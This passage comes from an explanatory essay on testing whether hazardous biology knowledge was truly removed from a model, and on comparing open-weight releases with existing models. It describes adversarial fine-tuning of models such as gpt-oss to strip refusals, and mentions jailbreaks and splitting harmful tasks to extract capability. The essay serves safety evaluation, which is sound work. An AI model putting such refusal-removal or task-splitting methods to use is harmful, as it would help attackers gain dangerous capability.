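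Requiring a model to pass every test also removes the need to correct for multiple tests. If Alder's true lead were at or above the margin under one attack, Alder would pass that test at most 5% of the time, so it would pass all of them at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that a model without the capability is more likely to fail at least one test, which the negative controls will reveal.

### A verdict on Alder

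Alder meets the margin after fine-tuning, with an upper bound of 4.4 points against four references. Suppose one other test gives a conflicting result. When the evaluator removes a direction from Alder's activations, its letter score rises to 41%, while the references stay at 34% under the same treatment. Alder's written answers don't improve. Shuffling the options brings its letter score back to 35%, so removing the direction had mostly made Alder favour a letter that happened to be correct more often.

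The evaluator also improves the fine-tuning test because it missed two controls. Alder's score stays the same under the new version, which catches all 20 fresh controls. The verdict could then read: "Within a budget of $10,000, we found no attack that gave Alder a lead of more than 4.4 points over models that never saw the filtered material, at 95% confidence. The original's lead was 25 points. Our tests caught all 20 models with hidden biology knowledge, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%."

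That supports the stated claim but not the broader claim that the biology is gone. If the steering result had persisted after the shuffling and also appeared in the written answers, Alder would have failed, no matter how many other tests it had passed.

### Comparing a release with what people already have

When developers decide whether to release a model's weights, they often ask whether the release would add much to what people can already do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked two questions about its open-weight models and answered no to both. The first, about absolute capability, was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second, about relative capability, was whether the release would significantly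 advance the biological capabilities of open models.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The fine-tuned biology model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability. On four outside biology tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

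Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models as they did gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which the public can't use. They treat this version as an upper limit on what attackers could extract from o3 with jailbreaks or by splitting up harmful tasks. If attackers actually get less, this comparison understates how much the release added.

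Equivalence margins would help here too. Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledge that their results are noisy, describe their fine-tuned models as within noise of the best existing open models, or marginally above them, on biology tests. But a difference within noise can still be large. One of the tests has 52 questions, and if two models each answered them once and scored about 50%, the unpaired standard error of their difference would be about ten percentage points. On that test, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models even before the extra fine-tuning. So the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little is a judgement across several tests, and the model might not meet a margin on each one.

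The study also includes a comparison closer to a test of removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous content out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved its biology-related data. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, after training both models in the same way not to refuse. The models scored similarly on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. They probably differ in other ways, so an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss would have been a better baseline than o4-mini.

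Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used much the same approach when it released its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling in July 2026. According to its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to existing open models on chemical, biological and cyber tasks. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model poses no risk of material uplift beyond what open models already offer. Neither document gives the scores behind this conclusion or specifies how large a difference would count as material. The company does call a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous-capability frontier "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

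UK AISI, a government body, recommends evaluating open-weight models after adversarial fine-tuning to estimate the worst case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats such worst-case tests and comparisons with existing models as separate analyses. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so it isn't official guidance. It notes that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones.

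Saying a model "adds little to what people already have" compares releasing it with not releasing it, while saying it "lacks the capability" compares it with a model without the knowledge. Either claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose anyone can already download a model that scores 58% on Alder's exam. Releasing the untreated Alder, which scores 59%, would add only one point, even though nothing has been removed from it. If the best available model scored only 25%, releasing the treated Alder, which scores 35.5%, would add 10.5 points, even though it lacks almost all of the original's advantage.

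A model can be close to expert level and still add little to what attackers can already do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biology knowledge, the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Another model with a similar score would add little, but it would clearly have the knowledge.

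When the baseline is the best available model, it also changes as new models are released. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's approach for this reason. If five developers in turn each release a model four points better than the best one available, every release stays within a five-point margin, but together they raise the available capability by 20 points. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation, and Wallace and colleagues cite it as a reason for developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best model available on a chosen date or a set level of expert performance.
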